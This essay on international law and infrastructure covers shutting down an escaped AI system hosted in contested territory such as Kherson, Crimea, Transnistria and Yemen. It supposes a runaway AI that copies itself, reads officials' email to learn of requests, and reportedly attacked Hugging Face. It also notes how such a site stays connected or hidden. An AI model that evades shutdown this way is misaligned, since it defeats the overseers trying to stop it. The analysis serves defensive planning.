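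These cases concern prisoners and pupils, so they are only an analogy for AI. By the same standard, Moldova could not excuse inaction in an AI emergency in Transnistria just because its police cannot enter. It could ask carriers to cut the links, press Russia to intervene and pass on what it knows about the system, though it might know very little. In the *Case of Mozer v. the Republic of Moldova and Russia*, Moldova told the court it had been unable to verify most of the facts because the Transnistrian authorities did not cooperate.

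The European court also held Russia responsible for abuses by the Transnistrian administration, which depended on Russian support. This went further than the ruling on Congo, where Uganda's support for rebel movements did not make it the occupier of the areas they ran. But Russia ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022.

### How Kherson's internet changed hands

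Outsiders can see when control of a network changes, sometimes to the minute. Network operators exchange announcements showing which addresses they can reach and by what route, and public collectors save these announcements. In *Rerouting of Kherson follows familiar gameplan*, Madory (2022) used these records to track internet routing in Kherson, which Russian forces had captured in March 2022. For the first two months of the occupation, the city's providers kept using Ukrainian upstream providers.

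At 16:12 UTC on April 30, internet service failed across Kherson. Khersontelecom, a local provider, came back online almost 24 hours later through Miranda-Media, the Crimean branch of Russia's state-owned carrier Rostelecom. Khersontelecom's owner wrote on Facebook that he'd had no choice. By the end of May 4, the Ukrainian links were working again and the company had switched back to them. A second outage began on May 30, and the links to Ukraine stayed down. Within a few days, every network in Kherson was either offline or connected through Miranda-Media.

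Other kinds of measurements agree with this account. *Turning Failure into Knowledge* (Holzbauer, 2026) describes a three-year survey, begun in March 2022, that sent a test message to every Ukrainian address every two hours and recorded which ones replied. In the outage of April 30, which followed damage to the last working backbone cable, 24 networks with addresses in the Kherson region disappeared from the routing records, most of them for about three days. During the later rerouting, replies from eight local providers took longer to arrive.

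Kentik's *Ukraine's Wartime Internet from the Inside* found a similar delay between Kyiv and Kherson from the start of June. Tomé and Belson (2022), in *Tracking shifts in Internet connectivity in Kherson, Ukraine*, observed the first switch in requests to the network company Cloudflare. Requests from Khersontelecom's customers moved from Cloudflare's data centers in Kyiv and Frankfurt to the one in Moscow.

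In April, Ukraine could have asked its own carriers to isolate a server in Kherson, but by June it would have needed a Russian company's cooperation. Madory also points out that the city had become dependent on a single upstream provider. This makes service fragile and servers easy to isolate, because whoever controls that provider can cut off everyone who relies on it. However, a site with its own satellite dish can stay connected even if every cable company cuts it off. Cloudflare's *One year of war in Ukraine* (2023) recorded a rise of more than 1,600 percent in Ukrainian traffic from the satellite service Starlink between mid-March and mid-December 2022.

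Most of the networks had stopped routing directly through Russia by October 22, and Ukrainian forces retook Kherson on November 11. One provider, Status, then had a ten-day outage in its address blocks there before service gradually returned. Engineers who reach a data center just after a change of control may therefore find it offline and be unable to tell quickly whether the AI system has stopped or is running on a generator.

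A team sent to shut down servers in such territory may also be cut off from outside help. On September 1, 2022, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency arrived at the Russian-held Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. Cloudflare found that two local networks went down that day and stayed down until September 10. Cloudflare did not establish why, but a shutdown team entering a similar site would be wise to bring its own communications equipment and written instructions.

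### Crimea's slower separation

The same change took more than three years in Crimea, which Russia annexed in March 2014. *The Internet in Crimea* (Fontugne, Ermoshina and Aben, 2020) combined 45 interviews with monthly routing data from 2012 to 2018. It estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how often routes to each Crimean network passed through a given carrier.

Russia announced a cable across the Kerch Strait in April 2014, and Miranda-Media began carrying Crimean traffic in July. Of the 78 Crimean networks active that year, 55 scored above 0.5 for dependence on Miranda-Media in at least one month. The other 23 kept most of their routes through Ukraine. Some of the 55 later shifted back toward Ukrainian carriers, which were cheaper and faster.

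Ukraine retained some power over computers in Crimea that it could no longer reach, because providers there still bought some of their connectivity from Ukrainian carriers. In May 2017, Ukraine's president ordered providers to block several popular Russian websites, and users in Crimea soon complained that they were seeing the Ukrainian blocking notice. The incident drew public attention to the remaining links, and Ukraine stopped carrying Crimean traffic in July. On July 19, two of the peninsula's largest providers moved all their routes to Miranda-Media within hours of each other. By the end of the year, nearly all Crimean traffic passed through two pairs of companies, each linking a provider in Crimea to a carrier in Russia.

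Cutting commercial ties with an occupied territory can be a reasonable sanction, but it also gives up a way to isolate a dangerous system there. A government in Ukraine's position might keep the ability to filter or cut particular routes while its carriers serve the territory, and should at least understand that it loses this ability when they stop.

### Tracing a server when the maps disagree

Investigators usually start by looking up the location of a server's internet address, but the result is unreliable in contested territory. Madory's *The Russification of Ukrainian IP Registration* shows that the registered country of dozens of address ranges in occupied Donetsk and Luhansk changed from Ukraine to Russia in 2022. One provider in Sevastopol had made the change on March 18, 2014, the day Russia signed the treaty annexing Crimea. Commercial location services mostly accept such entries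 without checking them, so neighboring addresses in Crimea can appear to be in different countries.

When a local administrator checked Holzbauer's list of Kherson providers, two were missing because they had leased addresses that the registry attributed to the Czech Republic. An emergency request based on the registry alone might have gone to Prague.

The registry is the RIPE NCC, a nonprofit in Amsterdam that allocates addresses in Europe, the Middle East and parts of Central Asia. In *Fulfilling Our Mandate in Wartime*, Ibrahim counts 50 autonomous systems whose country code the registry changed from Ukraine to Russia between February 2022 and May 2023, but only two of them passed to a new holder. The country code also changed for about 152,000 addresses, roughly a third of which passed to a new holder. *Internet Identifiers in time of war* counted 54 such autonomous systems by November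 2023 and traced most of the changes to the registry's general revision of how it records countries. A new country code is therefore weak evidence that anyone has seized a network. Investigators would do better to check the network's routes and latency, and then ask a local engineer.

### Cheap power in Transnistria and Abkhazia

Cryptocurrency mining shows that computing that uses a lot of power can grow in places that few or no states recognize. Transnistria legalized mining in 2018. Its power station had a capacity of about 2,500 megawatts, more than twice that of the data centers now operating in Johor. The station ran on Russian gas, which the region received without paying. The gas stopped on January 1, 2025. Homes lost heating, daily blackouts followed, and most of the region's industry shut down.

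In Abkhazia, on Georgia's Black Sea coast, cryptocurrency miners came for cheap hydroelectric power and overloaded the grid. The authorities banned mining in 2018, legalized it in September 2020 and banned it again that December as blackouts spread. Police raided sites and disconnected machines, but miners had hidden equipment in homes and disused buildings, and power shortages persisted.

An unrecognized authority can have its own reasons to switch computers off and the police to do it. Abkhazia's difficulty was finding all the computers, a technical and institutional problem much like those recognized states face.

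Outsiders could isolate Transnistria more easily than Abkhazia. Transnistria lies between land that Moldova and Ukraine control, so every cable leaving it has to cross one of them. Abkhazia borders Russia and sends most of its traffic through it. A government planning for an AI emergency in either place would find a map of the cables more useful than a ruling on sovereignty.

### Two telecommunications authorities in Yemen

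A civil war can leave one country with two sets of officials. When the Houthi movement took Yemen's capital, Sanaa, in 2014, it gained control of the main internet provider, YemenNet, and of TeleYemen, which manages international connections. The internationally recognized government, based in Aden, launched a competing provider, Aden Net, in 2018, but many people in government-held areas still depended on the network run from Sanaa.

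A foreign response team that wanted to isolate a server in Aden might have to contact officials there and in Sanaa. The government could send police to the building, but if the server used YemenNet, the engineers who could block it remotely would be working under the Houthis. Either side might refuse to act on information from the other.

Force was an imprecise substitute for cooperation in Yemen. In January 2022, the Saudi-led coalition supporting the government hit a telecommunications building in the port of Hodeidah in an air strike. Most of the country, including areas on the government's side, lost internet access for about four days. The strike did not damage machines in other buildings, so a similar strike against an AI system would cut it off from the internet for a few days at best.

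### Contact without recognition

International law forbids states to recognize territorial gains made through serious breaches, such as conquest, or to help maintain them. It does not forbid communicating with the authorities in control. In a 1971 opinion on South Africa's illegal rule over Namibia, the International Court of Justice accepted that some official acts, such as registering births and marriages, should keep their effect because ignoring them would harm the inhabitants. Giving local police a server's address and asking them to unplug the machine should be easier to defend than sending money or permanent equipment.

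Georgia and Abkhazia have had to cooperate in this way since the 1990s. The Enguri hydroelectric plant's dam is on land that Georgia controls and its generators are in Abkhazia, so neither side can operate the plant alone. They share the electricity, although Georgia does not recognize the Abkhaz authorities. Abkhazia receives its share free of charge, at considerable cost to Georgia.

The European Union's monitoring mission in Georgia runs a hotline through which the parties, including Russia, can report incidents. Regular meetings about Abkhazia stopped from 2012 to 2016 and again in 2018, but the hotline stayed open. In an AI emergency, an existing hotline would be more useful than a new agreement, because the system could copy itself before diplomats had settled how to name the parties.

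Technical bodies avoid some of these disputes by dealing with companies. The RIPE NCC asks network operators in disputed areas to provide whatever registration documents they can, and Ibrahim explains that the registry can "neither recognise nor deny" a state's authority over a region. This keeps the records usable, but it has angered Ukraine. Ukrinform's *Weaponization of stolen IP addresses* objects that after Ukrainian providers lost addresses under occupation, the registry re-registered them to Russian companies, and that Russia uses these addresses for cyberattacks.

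The RIPE NCC prevents sanctioned organizations from acquiring or transferring IP addresses but does not cancel the ones they hold, according to *How Russia's Invasion of Ukraine Impacted the Internet Peering* (Chatzivasileiou, Kornilakis and colleagues, 2024). A company might also need a sanctions license before sending an engineer or replacement parts to such an organization.

Contacting an authority is also risky because it might seize a powerful AI system once it learns that one is running in its territory. Outsiders could limit this risk by asking the authority to cut power to a particular building without fully explaining why, but officials who don't know the reason have less cause to hurry.

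### Whether AI systems would run there

A very large AI cluster is unlikely to appear in most of these places. Building a campus like the one in Johor described earlier costs billions of dollars, and American export controls restrict where advanced chips can go. Lenders would struggle to recover a building in Transnistria if the owner defaulted. Power there can also fail quickly, as the region's gas crisis shows, and Abkhazia cannot reliably supply its own residents with electricity in winter.

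Crimea has steadier power. Holzbauer found that it escaped two winters of outages in the rest of Ukraine because it draws electricity from the Russian grid. But Russia has safer places to put scarce chips. A government is more likely to lose control of an existing large cluster when fighting reaches it, as it reached Kherson's networks.

Smaller sites that only run models are much more plausible. A model with one trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, takes up 500 gigabytes if each is stored in four bits. A standard server with eight Nvidia H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of chip memory and draws about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as three Bitcoin-mining machines. Downloading the model at one gigabit per second would take about 67 minutes. If cooling and other equipment added 40 percent to the servers' power use, a one-megawatt mining hall could run about 70 of them. The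 owner would need better cooling and steadier electricity than miners do, and would have to obtain a few hundred restricted chips.

Land that nobody governs is a poor place even for a small site. Fuel, spare parts and a network connection all need guarding, so the operator would probably have to pay a local armed group for protection. That group would then be the authority able to stop the machines, but it would lose income by doing so.

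## Telling inability from refusal, and what the law allows in each case

A recognized government can share in that income too. It may tell foreign diplomats that it cannot reach a server hall in a rebel-held district while its own officials take a cut of the rent. Foreign governments have to judge the claim before they can decide what to send. They lose time and a willing partner if they treat a government that needs help as an accomplice. If they believe one that is only pretending to be unable to act, they may give it the server's address and a warning that someone is about to act.

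### Why a government might claim inability

A government may be unwilling to act because it profits from the system, welcomes the harm to a rival, or doesn't want to confront a powerful company or militia that protects the site. It then has reason to claim that it can't act, since the claim invites sympathy and perhaps free equipment, while an open refusal invites sanctions. It also has a legal motive, because the law generally excuses a state that truly could not stop harm from its territory and blames one that could have.

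Some governments claim that they can act against threats on their territory even when other states doubt it. According to *The Unable or Unwilling Doctrine* (Blum and Goldberg, 2022), Pakistan repeatedly insisted that it could deal with terrorists inside its borders, but the United States evidently doubted this and continued its drone strikes there. Admitting weakness can embolden a government's opponents at home. A government's statements about its own abilities are therefore poor evidence of either ability or inability.

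### What a host state owes other states

The leading case on due diligence concerns two British destroyers that struck mines in the Corfu Channel, off the coast of Albania, in October 1946. More than 40 sailors died. Albania denied knowing about the mines. In 1949 the International Court of Justice concluded that nobody could have laid them without Albania's knowledge, because Albania watched the channel closely. It held Albania responsible for failing to warn the ships, though it did not establish who had laid the mines.

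The court also held that Britain had violated Albanian sovereignty three weeks after the explosions, when the Royal Navy swept the channel for mines without Albania's consent. Albania's failure did not entitle Britain to enter and remove the danger itself.

Blum and Goldberg conclude from this and later cases that a breach of due diligence has three conditions: the state knew or should have known about the threat, it had the capacity to deal with it, and it failed to act diligently. The court applied the second condition, capacity, in the Congo case, where it declined to treat the government's inaction against rebels in remote mountains as toleration of them.

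Capacity in this sense means practical ability. Blum and Goldberg conclude that a state cannot excuse itself by pointing to gaps in its own law, which implies a duty to create the necessary powers in advance. On that view, a government would have a good defense if it had lost control of the road to a data center, but a poor one if its officials could not obtain a shutdown order in time. Estonia is more lenient and considers a state's "technical, political and legal capacities," according to its 2021 position in *Due diligence*, a collection of national statements kept by CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated cyber defense center.

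Whether the duty binds states in cyberspace is still disputed. Dias and Coco contrast two texts in *Cyber due diligence in international law*. In 2015, a United Nations expert group agreed that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts committed through information technology, but explicitly called this a voluntary norm. Two years later, the second edition of the *Tallinn Manual*, an unofficial expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, concluded that a binding rule already existed.

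Ireland and Japan agree with the manual that a breach makes a state legally responsible. Japan measures the duty partly by the seriousness of the operation and the state's capacity to influence the people behind it. Under the Czech Republic's *Position paper on the application of international law in cyberspace* (2024), a state that takes all reasonable measures is not responsible if it still cannot stop the harm, and its money, technology and general means count in judging what was reasonable. The African Union likewise limits the duty to measures within a state's capacity and means, according to CCDCOE.

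New Zealand is not yet convinced that a binding duty of due diligence exists in cyberspace, and would apply any such duty only to states that actually know about the activity. Israel argues that the duty developed in fields such as environmental law, where a government usually supervises the polluting plant, and that most of cyberspace is private. Kenny (2023) objects more broadly that due diligence is part of particular rules of international law and cannot create obligations for every field by itself. The UN working group on the subject finished in July 2025 by setting up a permanent forum for further talks, according to Ireland's *International law and cyberspace*.

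The practical difference is smaller than this argument suggests. Every state that accepts the duty asks only for feasible measures, and most of those that doubt it still cooperate through their incident-response teams. The Netherlands holds that it may ask another country to shut down servers used in an attack on it, whether or not a state is behind the attack. A host state that received such a request about an AI system could not easily claim later that it had no notice. Canada would not expect a state with limited technology to respond to something it had failed to detect, but would expect a response once the state knew.

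The older wording fits an AI emergency awkwardly. Only states can commit internationally wrongful acts, so a strict reading of the UN norm might exclude a system that no state controls. The *Tallinn Manual* instead covers operations that affect other states' rights and have serious adverse consequences for them, and a runaway system that disabled foreign hospitals could meet that description. Dias and Coco also write that due diligence may cover harm regardless of who or what caused it.

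A host state may weigh the damage that a shutdown would do. Schmitt and Watts (2016), in *Beyond State-Centrism*, apply this to a state that could stop an attack only by shutting down large parts of its national network. Kazakhstan's 2022 blackout shows how severe that damage can be. If a foreign team could isolate the single server instead, such a state would find it much harder to justify doing nothing. Blum and Goldberg cite a related argument by the lawyer Kimberley Trapp that international support for fighting terrorism has raised what each state has to do. As more help becomes available, a state's continued inability to act looks more like refusal.

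### The "unwilling or unable" doctrine

According to the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, a state under attack may use force against a group in another country if the group poses an imminent danger and the local government is unwilling or unable to stop it. The doctrine does not require that country's consent or the UN Security Council's authorization.

*The Geography of Cyber Conflict* (Deeks, 2013) applies the doctrine to servers. In its example, someone hacks into the Israeli air force's command center and sends false coordinates to its aircraft. Two jets lose contact and crash into the Mediterranean. Israel traces the attack to several servers in Turkey and has good evidence that the armed group Hezbollah is responsible. Israel can disable the servers and believes that nothing else will end the attack.

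The case for letting Israel act starts from a state's right to defend itself against an armed attack, which allows force only when necessary. If Turkey can and will switch off the servers, an Israeli operation is unnecessary and therefore unlawful. If Turkey can't or won't, barring Israel from acting would require it to keep losing aircraft while respecting a border that the attackers ignore. Deeks sees the doctrine as a compromise because it gives the host the first chance to act. She traces it to the law of neutrality, under which a country at war could act against enemy forces in a neutral state that failed to stop them. Blum and Goldberg count at least ten countries that openly endorse the doctrine, including the United States, Germany and Australia.

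Deeks would require the victim, before acting alone, to seek the host's consent or cooperation, ask it to end the attack and give it adequate time to do so. The victim should then judge in good faith whether the host has the skill to succeed, whether its plan is reasonable, and how it has behaved in the past. If a reasonable state would expect the plan to work, the victim should accept it even if it would rather do the job itself. Deeks would probably favor the host's plan even if it meant switching off the server and losing a chance to gather intelligence on the attacker. The victim can tell almost at once whether a plan against a cyberattack has worked, so trying the host's plan first usually causes little delay.

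She allows the victim state to act without asking the host first if the host is colluding with the attacker or likely to warn it. In an AI emergency, the victim could nearly always cite a risk of warning the system, because a capable system that was reading officials' email might learn of the request without any collusion. The victim could reduce that risk by making the request by telephone or through an ambassador's visit.

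Blum and Goldberg also suggest that if the host lacks only information or technology, the law might require the victim to offer them, and allow it to act alone only if the host refuses or the joint effort fails. Dawood Ahmed, whom they cite, would require the victim to explain to the Security Council why it considers the host ineffective. Governments that invoke the doctrine have not publicly accepted any such list of conditions.

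Opponents reply that the UN Charter bans force between states, with a narrow exception for self-defense that they read as covering only attacks by a state or on its behalf. On this reading, a country keeps its protection from foreign force even when criminals or terrorists launch attacks from its territory. France takes this position on cyberattacks specifically, holding that a state's inability to prevent an attack from its territory cannot create an exception to the ban on force.

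Critics also object that the state that wants to use force decides whether the other state is unable to act, and no independent body checks the decision. Russia attacked Chechen rebels in Georgia on this basis. Georgia had been building up its forces and had acted against the rebels, but Russia found its efforts unsatisfactory. A strong state could likewise find a weak state's attempt to trace an AI system unsatisfactory.

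The objection about self-judging is harder to answer. Deeks's conditions would restrain a government that applied them honestly, but a host state's cyber capacity is usually secret, so even that government would be partly guessing whether the host could act.

### Who pays for the damage

Most writers treat "unable" and "unwilling" as interchangeable, since either can justify force. Blum and Goldberg argue that they should have different consequences. They borrow the reason from private law, where someone who justifiably uses another's property in an emergency may still have to pay for damaging it. In a 1910 Minnesota case, a ship's crew kept their vessel tied to a dock during a storm, and it battered the dock. The court thought the crew had acted prudently but still made the ship's owner pay for the damage.

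Applied to states, this means the intervening state may have been right to enter but owes the host compensation for harm to anyone or anything that was not a legitimate target. It may also owe compensation for violating the host's sovereignty. The host loses some or all of its claim only if it was seriously at fault, meaning something close to deliberate indifference. On this view, the United States would owe Pakistan compensation for the raid that killed Osama bin Laden even if some Pakistani officials had known where he was, but not if the government had sympathized with his war on the United States.

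Many international lawyers disagree because they think a justified act creates no duty to pay. Blum and Goldberg answer that the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, the standard statement of these rules, expressly leave open whether compensation is owed. Their proposal would suit shared data centers, where a foreign operation against one tenant can easily damage others. Deeks reports that when the US military took down a Saudi website in 2008, it accidentally disrupted more than 300 servers, some of them in Texas and Germany. The proposal would also give a government that refused to act a financial reason to claim it was unable to.

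### Why most shutdowns need a different legal basis

Deeks assumes that a state is responding to an armed attack, but few server shutdowns would be a response to one. The International Court of Justice reserves that term for the gravest uses of force, although the United States applies it to any use of force. Schmitt and Watts report that the *Tallinn Manual* experts agreed that Stuxnet, malicious software used against Iran's nuclear program, was a use of force, but only some considered it an armed attack.

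An AI system that crashed aircraft or caused deaths in hospitals might give the victim grounds for self-defense. Stealing passwords, emptying accounts or copying itself onto rented machines almost certainly would not. The Hugging Face intrusion was serious, but it destroyed nothing physical. The victim's claim to self-defense is weakest before a system does catastrophic damage, which is also the best time to stop it.

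A foreign agency that remotely switched off a server would probably need some legal justification even if it used no force. Schmitt and Watts consider it a violation of sovereignty to enter a system in another state without permission and alter or destroy its data. New Zealand takes the more permissive view that sovereignty does not prohibit necessary defensive measures with minimally destructive effects. Ending one program on one rented machine might qualify.

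A victim state may also be able to take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to push the host state to resume meeting its obligations. An example is hacking a server on the host's territory after the host has neglected its duty of due diligence. Countermeasures must be proportionate to the host's own breach, which may be much less serious than the attack. *Police Your Own* (Strasberg and Gherezghiher, 2025) proposes letting capable states take countermeasures on behalf of weaker victims, under a test adapted from Deeks. Estonia, Austria, Costa Rica, Ireland and Poland accept collective countermeasures in some form, while France and Canada do not.

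A host state that has honestly done its best has breached no obligation, so other states have fewer legal options against it than against a negligent host. The main option left is the plea of necessity.

| Legal basis | Main condition | If the host is truly unable |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The host's government agrees | Available |
| Countermeasures | The host has breached a duty it owes | Unavailable if it took all feasible steps |
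| Necessity | The act is the only way to avert a grave and imminent peril | Available in principle |
| Self-defense under "unwilling or unable" | An armed attack has occurred or is imminent | Available only if one accepts the doctrine |

Article 25 of the articles on state responsibility lets a state plead necessity for breaking an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. Schmitt and Watts conclude that a victim could use this plea to justify hacking into the servers behind an attack, even if the host state had broken no rule. Japan accepts that the plea is available when the article's conditions are met.

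Necessity requires that the act be "the only way", so a state can't act alone if the host could do the job with some help. The state must therefore first ask the host to act and offer to help, much as Deeks's test requires. The act must also not seriously impair an essential interest of the host. Stopping a single rented machine should meet that condition, but cutting power to a building that holds a country's immigration records, like the one in Surabaya, might not. Lawyers disagree about whether necessity can ever justify force. Some accept small, brief incursions, while others hold that the only exceptions to the ban on force are those in the UN Charter.

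A state also cannot use the plea if it contributed to the emergency. If the escaped system came from an American laboratory that the US government had barely regulated, a host state could object that the United States had helped cause the emergency. The International Law Commission requires the contribution to be substantial, and nobody has tested whether weak regulation of a private company would count. The objection could come up often, because the governments most able to shut down a foreign server may well be the ones with the most AI developers at home.

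### How a court has tested inability

The best-developed legal test of inability comes from criminal law. The International Criminal Court must leave a case to national authorities who are pursuing it, unless they are unwilling or unable to do so genuinely. To determine inability under Article 17(3) of the court's statute, judges consider whether a "total or substantial collapse or unavailability" of the national judicial system has left the state unable to obtain the accused or the necessary evidence and testimony, or otherwise unable to carry out its proceedings.

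In 2013, the International Criminal Court found Libya unable to try one suspect but able to try another. The court wanted both Saif al-Islam Gaddafi, a son of the country's former ruler, and Abdullah Al-Senussi, the former intelligence chief, over the violent suppression of protests in 2011. Libya asked to try both men itself and insisted that it could. In May, judges found it unable to try Gaddafi because a militia in the town of Zintan was holding him and would not hand him over, the authorities could not protect witnesses adequately, and he had no defense lawyer. In October, they found Libya able to try Al-Senussi. He had no lawyer either, and the country was no safer, but the government held him in a prison in Tripoli and had gathered evidence.

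The appeal judges upheld both results, but they decided Gaddafi's case on another ground and did not rule on inability. In 2015 a court in Tripoli sentenced both men to death, Gaddafi in his absence because Zintan still held him.

This test is useful because it applies to a particular case. Libya's courts functioned, yet they were unavailable for one defendant. For a hosted AI system, the equivalent questions are whether the government can reach the building, obtain the records that identify the machine, and complete the shutdown. A weak state might be able to do this for a server in its capital but not for one in a border town.

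The test is too slow to copy directly. The judges took 13 months to decide on Gaddafi and about six on Al-Senussi. Libya also wanted to keep the cases, which gave it reason to exaggerate its abilities, so the judges had little need to look for feigned inability.

### Practical signs

Foreign officials with only a few hours would have to rely on evidence they can get quickly, and past enforcement is a good place to start. If police traced and seized a rented server in an illegal gambling case last year, the government has shown that it has the legal power, the engineers and access to at least one site. The past case has to involve a similar task. Kazakhstan's nationwide internet shutdown, for example, is little evidence that it could find a single server.

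Outsiders can learn more from the content of a government's reply than from its speed. A slow reply could mean that the government is stalling or that nobody was on duty. Even OpenAI needed a week to learn that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. A government that really cannot act can usually name what it lacks, such as a court order, an engineer or a safe road, and outsiders can check some of these claims. Outsiders have more reason to suspect refusal if a new obstacle appears each time they remove one.

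Whether a government grants access also helps show whether it is unable or unwilling to act. An unable government has reason to share network logs, introduce foreign engineers to the data center's operator and let someone confirm whether the machines are still on. But Deeks notes that states guard the details of their own networks and cyber tools even from countries they are helping. Refusing to explain how the national response team works is therefore normal, but this kind of secrecy does not easily explain a refusal to let anyone check whether a particular rack has power.

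The most revealing test is to offer the government, for free, exactly what it says it lacks. If it accepts, the problem may be solved, and if it refuses, it can no longer use that lack as an excuse. The help must match the claim, because lending a network engineer is no use to a government that cannot get through rebel lines to reach the site.

### How much a refusal proves

Refusing help is evidence that a government is only pretending to be unable to act, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often honest governments also refuse. In an example with invented figures, 200 governments say they are unable to shut down an AI system, and half of them are telling the truth. Before any offer of help, the chance that a given claim is true is therefore 50 percent.

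Suppose that 80 percent of the unable governments and 20 percent of the pretenders accept free help. Then 20 unable governments and 80 pretenders refuse, and the probability that a government that refuses is truly unable is:

*20 ÷ (20 + 80) = 20%*

Now suppose that only half of the unable governments accept, because the others are afraid to let foreigners in. The pretenders behave as before:

*50 ÷ (50 + 80) ≈ 38%*

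The same refusal is now much weaker evidence of bad faith, although the pretenders have not changed. Officials who underestimate how frightened or proud an honest government may be will see bad faith too readily. At 38 percent, more than a third of the governments they accused would be innocent.

A government's acceptance of help can also mislead. With the first set of figures, a government that accepts has an 80 percent chance of being unable to act. Pretenders will learn from this. If 60 percent of them start accepting help and then delaying the team at the airport, the figure drops to 80 ÷ (80 + 60), or about 57 percent. Events after the acceptance then become better evidence, especially whether the engineers reach the machines.

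Later evidence can raise the estimate again. A government that has refused help might have a 38 percent chance of being truly unable to act, which is odds of 5 to 8. Suppose it then hands over complete network logs within a day. If 60 percent of unable governments would do that, but only 20 percent of those pretending to be unable, the odds triple to 15 to 8, or about 65 percent.

Multiplying this way assumes that each sign provides separate information. A government that fears foreign spies may refuse both the engineers and the logs for the same reason, so counting the refusals as two independent pieces of evidence would make it look guiltier than it is.

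### When a government is both unable and afraid

Russia turned down help it needed after the submarine *Kursk* sank in the Barents Sea on August 12, 2000. Russian rescue vehicles repeatedly failed to attach to the escape hatch. Britain and Norway offered assistance within days, but the *Kursk* was one of the navy's most modern vessels, and Russia did not accept until August 16. Norwegian divers opened the hatch on August 21 and found the compartment flooded. All 118 men had died, most or all probably before any foreign team could have arrived. Russia's first refusals did not prove that it could manage the rescue by itself.

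Blum and Goldberg give two political reasons why an unable government might withhold consent to a foreign military operation. It may already be struggling for legitimacy at home and look weaker still if foreign forces arrive. It may also fear that the attackers will turn on it for siding with their target. They conclude that withholding consent does not by itself make an unable state unwilling.

Data centers also give states commercial reasons to refuse foreign help. Malaysia's appeal as neutral ground would suffer if American government engineers entered a building in Johor that also housed Chinese customers' servers. Those customers might leave, even if the engineers touched only one machine. Malaysia could therefore have a sound reason to keep the engineers out even if it lacked the skill to find that machine itself.

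Foreign governments can test whether a host is unable or unwilling to act by changing who offers help and how much access the help requires. A host that turns away American engineers and their equipment might accept the same equipment from Singapore, or let its own staff do the work with a foreign specialist advising by telephone. If it does, it probably refused the first offer because it feared the Americans. If it also rejects free telephone advice that would reveal nothing, the case that it is unable to act becomes much weaker.

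## Foreign help at the host government's request

Foreign engineers who come at the host government's invitation avoid most of the legal problems of acting unilaterally. They do not have to prove an armed attack, a neglected duty or a grave peril, but they need clear consent from someone entitled to give it and can do only what it covers. A state that helps on these terms is an assisting state, whether it sends people, equipment or technical help.

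### What consent does in law

Under Article 20 of the articles on state responsibility, a state's valid consent makes another state's otherwise unlawful act lawful between the two, as long as the act stays within the limits of the consent. According to the International Law Commission's commentary, permission for commercial aircraft to cross a country does not cover aircraft carrying troops, and permission to station soldiers for a fixed period does not cover their staying longer. By the same reasoning, permission to unplug one rack of servers would not cover copying the disks in another.

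A host state can consent in advance or while the act is under way. If it approves only afterwards, it gives up its right to complain. The state must consent freely, and fraud, error, corruption or coercion can invalidate its consent. It must also express its consent, so an assisting state cannot act on the assumption that the host would have agreed if anyone had reached its officials in time.

A state can sometimes consent through its conduct. In 1911 an arbitral tribunal held that France had implicitly consented to the British arrest of Savarkar, an Indian prisoner, on French soil, because a French gendarme had helped. A foreign team would still be unwise to assume that a state has consented because a security guard opens the door of a data center.

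The host government's consent does not change what the assisting state owes to third countries. Malaysia could let Singaporean engineers into a server in Johor, but it could not authorize them to enter a relay in Japan or release Singapore from a promise it had made to the owner of a data embassy.

A host government's consent to foreign help does not change its domestic law. If its police have no power to enter a private data center and stop a customer's program, inviting foreign engineers does not create that power. Foreign help can therefore make up for a lack of skill much more easily than a lack of legal authority.

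### Who can say yes

Which official can give consent depends on what the assisting state wants to do. The commission's commentary contrasts the search of an embassy, which the head of the mission can allow, with the building of a military base. A telecommunications regulator might be able to invite a network engineer, but soldiers guarding that engineer would need approval from a much more senior official. If the assisting state knew, or should have known, that the official lacked authority, the consent may be invalid.

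It is harder to decide whether a government can invite foreign forces when it has lost most of its territory. In *The modern practice of intervention by invitation in Africa*, Erika de Wet concludes that effective control, more than democratic legitimacy, is still the starting point for deciding who the government is. But once other states recognize a government, it has wide discretion to invite foreign forces.

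Whether a leader's request can justify foreign intervention depends heavily on whether other states still recognize that leader. Yemen's president, Abdrabbuh Mansur Hadi, asked for military help in March 2015, after the Houthis had taken the capital. Most governments still recognized Hadi, and the Saudi-led coalition relied on his request. Russia cited an invitation from Viktor Yanukovych for its intervention in Crimea in 2014, but Yanukovych had fled Kyiv, Ukraine's parliament had replaced him, and few states accepted the claim. The International Law Association's *Use of Force* (2022), an interim report by a committee of lawyers, lists both interventions and warns that states can abuse consent of doubtful validity.

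An invitation from the government in Aden would not give anyone physical access to a server in Sanaa. It could matter a great deal if a foreign agency were able to stop the program remotely, because the agency would then have a recognized government's permission and would not need to reach the server.

*Military assistance on request* (2011), a resolution by the Institut de Droit International, an association of international lawyers, is the most detailed statement of the rules for sending troops. It requires a valid and specific request from the host, made for the particular case even if a treaty already provides for help. The host can withdraw its consent at any time, regardless of any treaty. The UN secretary-general must receive notice of any request that leads to assistance. The assisting state may not use the help to coerce the host or to support a government against its own population.

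The resolution is not binding. It covers only armed forces, not civilian engineers, and only unrest below the level of civil war. The International Law Association's committee also considers civil wars, but it deals only with help that would be an unlawful use of force without consent. Ending one program on a rented machine would probably not amount to a use of force. An assisting state that followed the resolution anyway would face little risk from a later legal challenge.

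### From request to exit

A consensual operation starts with a request from the host government. For an AI system, the host would give the server's address, the evidence that the operator has lost control, and the kind of help it needs. The two governments then agree on who may come, what they may touch, how long they may stay and who pays for damage. They usually record these terms in an exchange of letters. Somalia's government used such letters to let foreign navies pursue pirates. If the servers are private, the host also needs an order or warrant under its own law.

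The host government then chooses which networks or buildings the foreign team can access, provides passwords and an escort, and gets the data center's operator to cooperate. If the team works remotely, the host must also decide whether to give it an account on the machines or have it tell local staff what to type. Working through local staff is slower but reveals less to the foreign team.

The technical action should be as narrow as the emergency allows, and somebody should test it first if there is time. Isolation normally comes before shutdown, partly because cutting the power wipes a server's working memory, which may hold the only record of what the system was doing and where it had sent copies.

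Collecting evidence poses a problem that it doesn't with ordinary malware. Investigators usually copy the disks and take the copies home. If the disks hold a powerful AI model, the team would leave with a working copy of the system it came to stop, and the host would have given away a valuable asset. The two governments need to agree beforehand whether anyone may keep the model.

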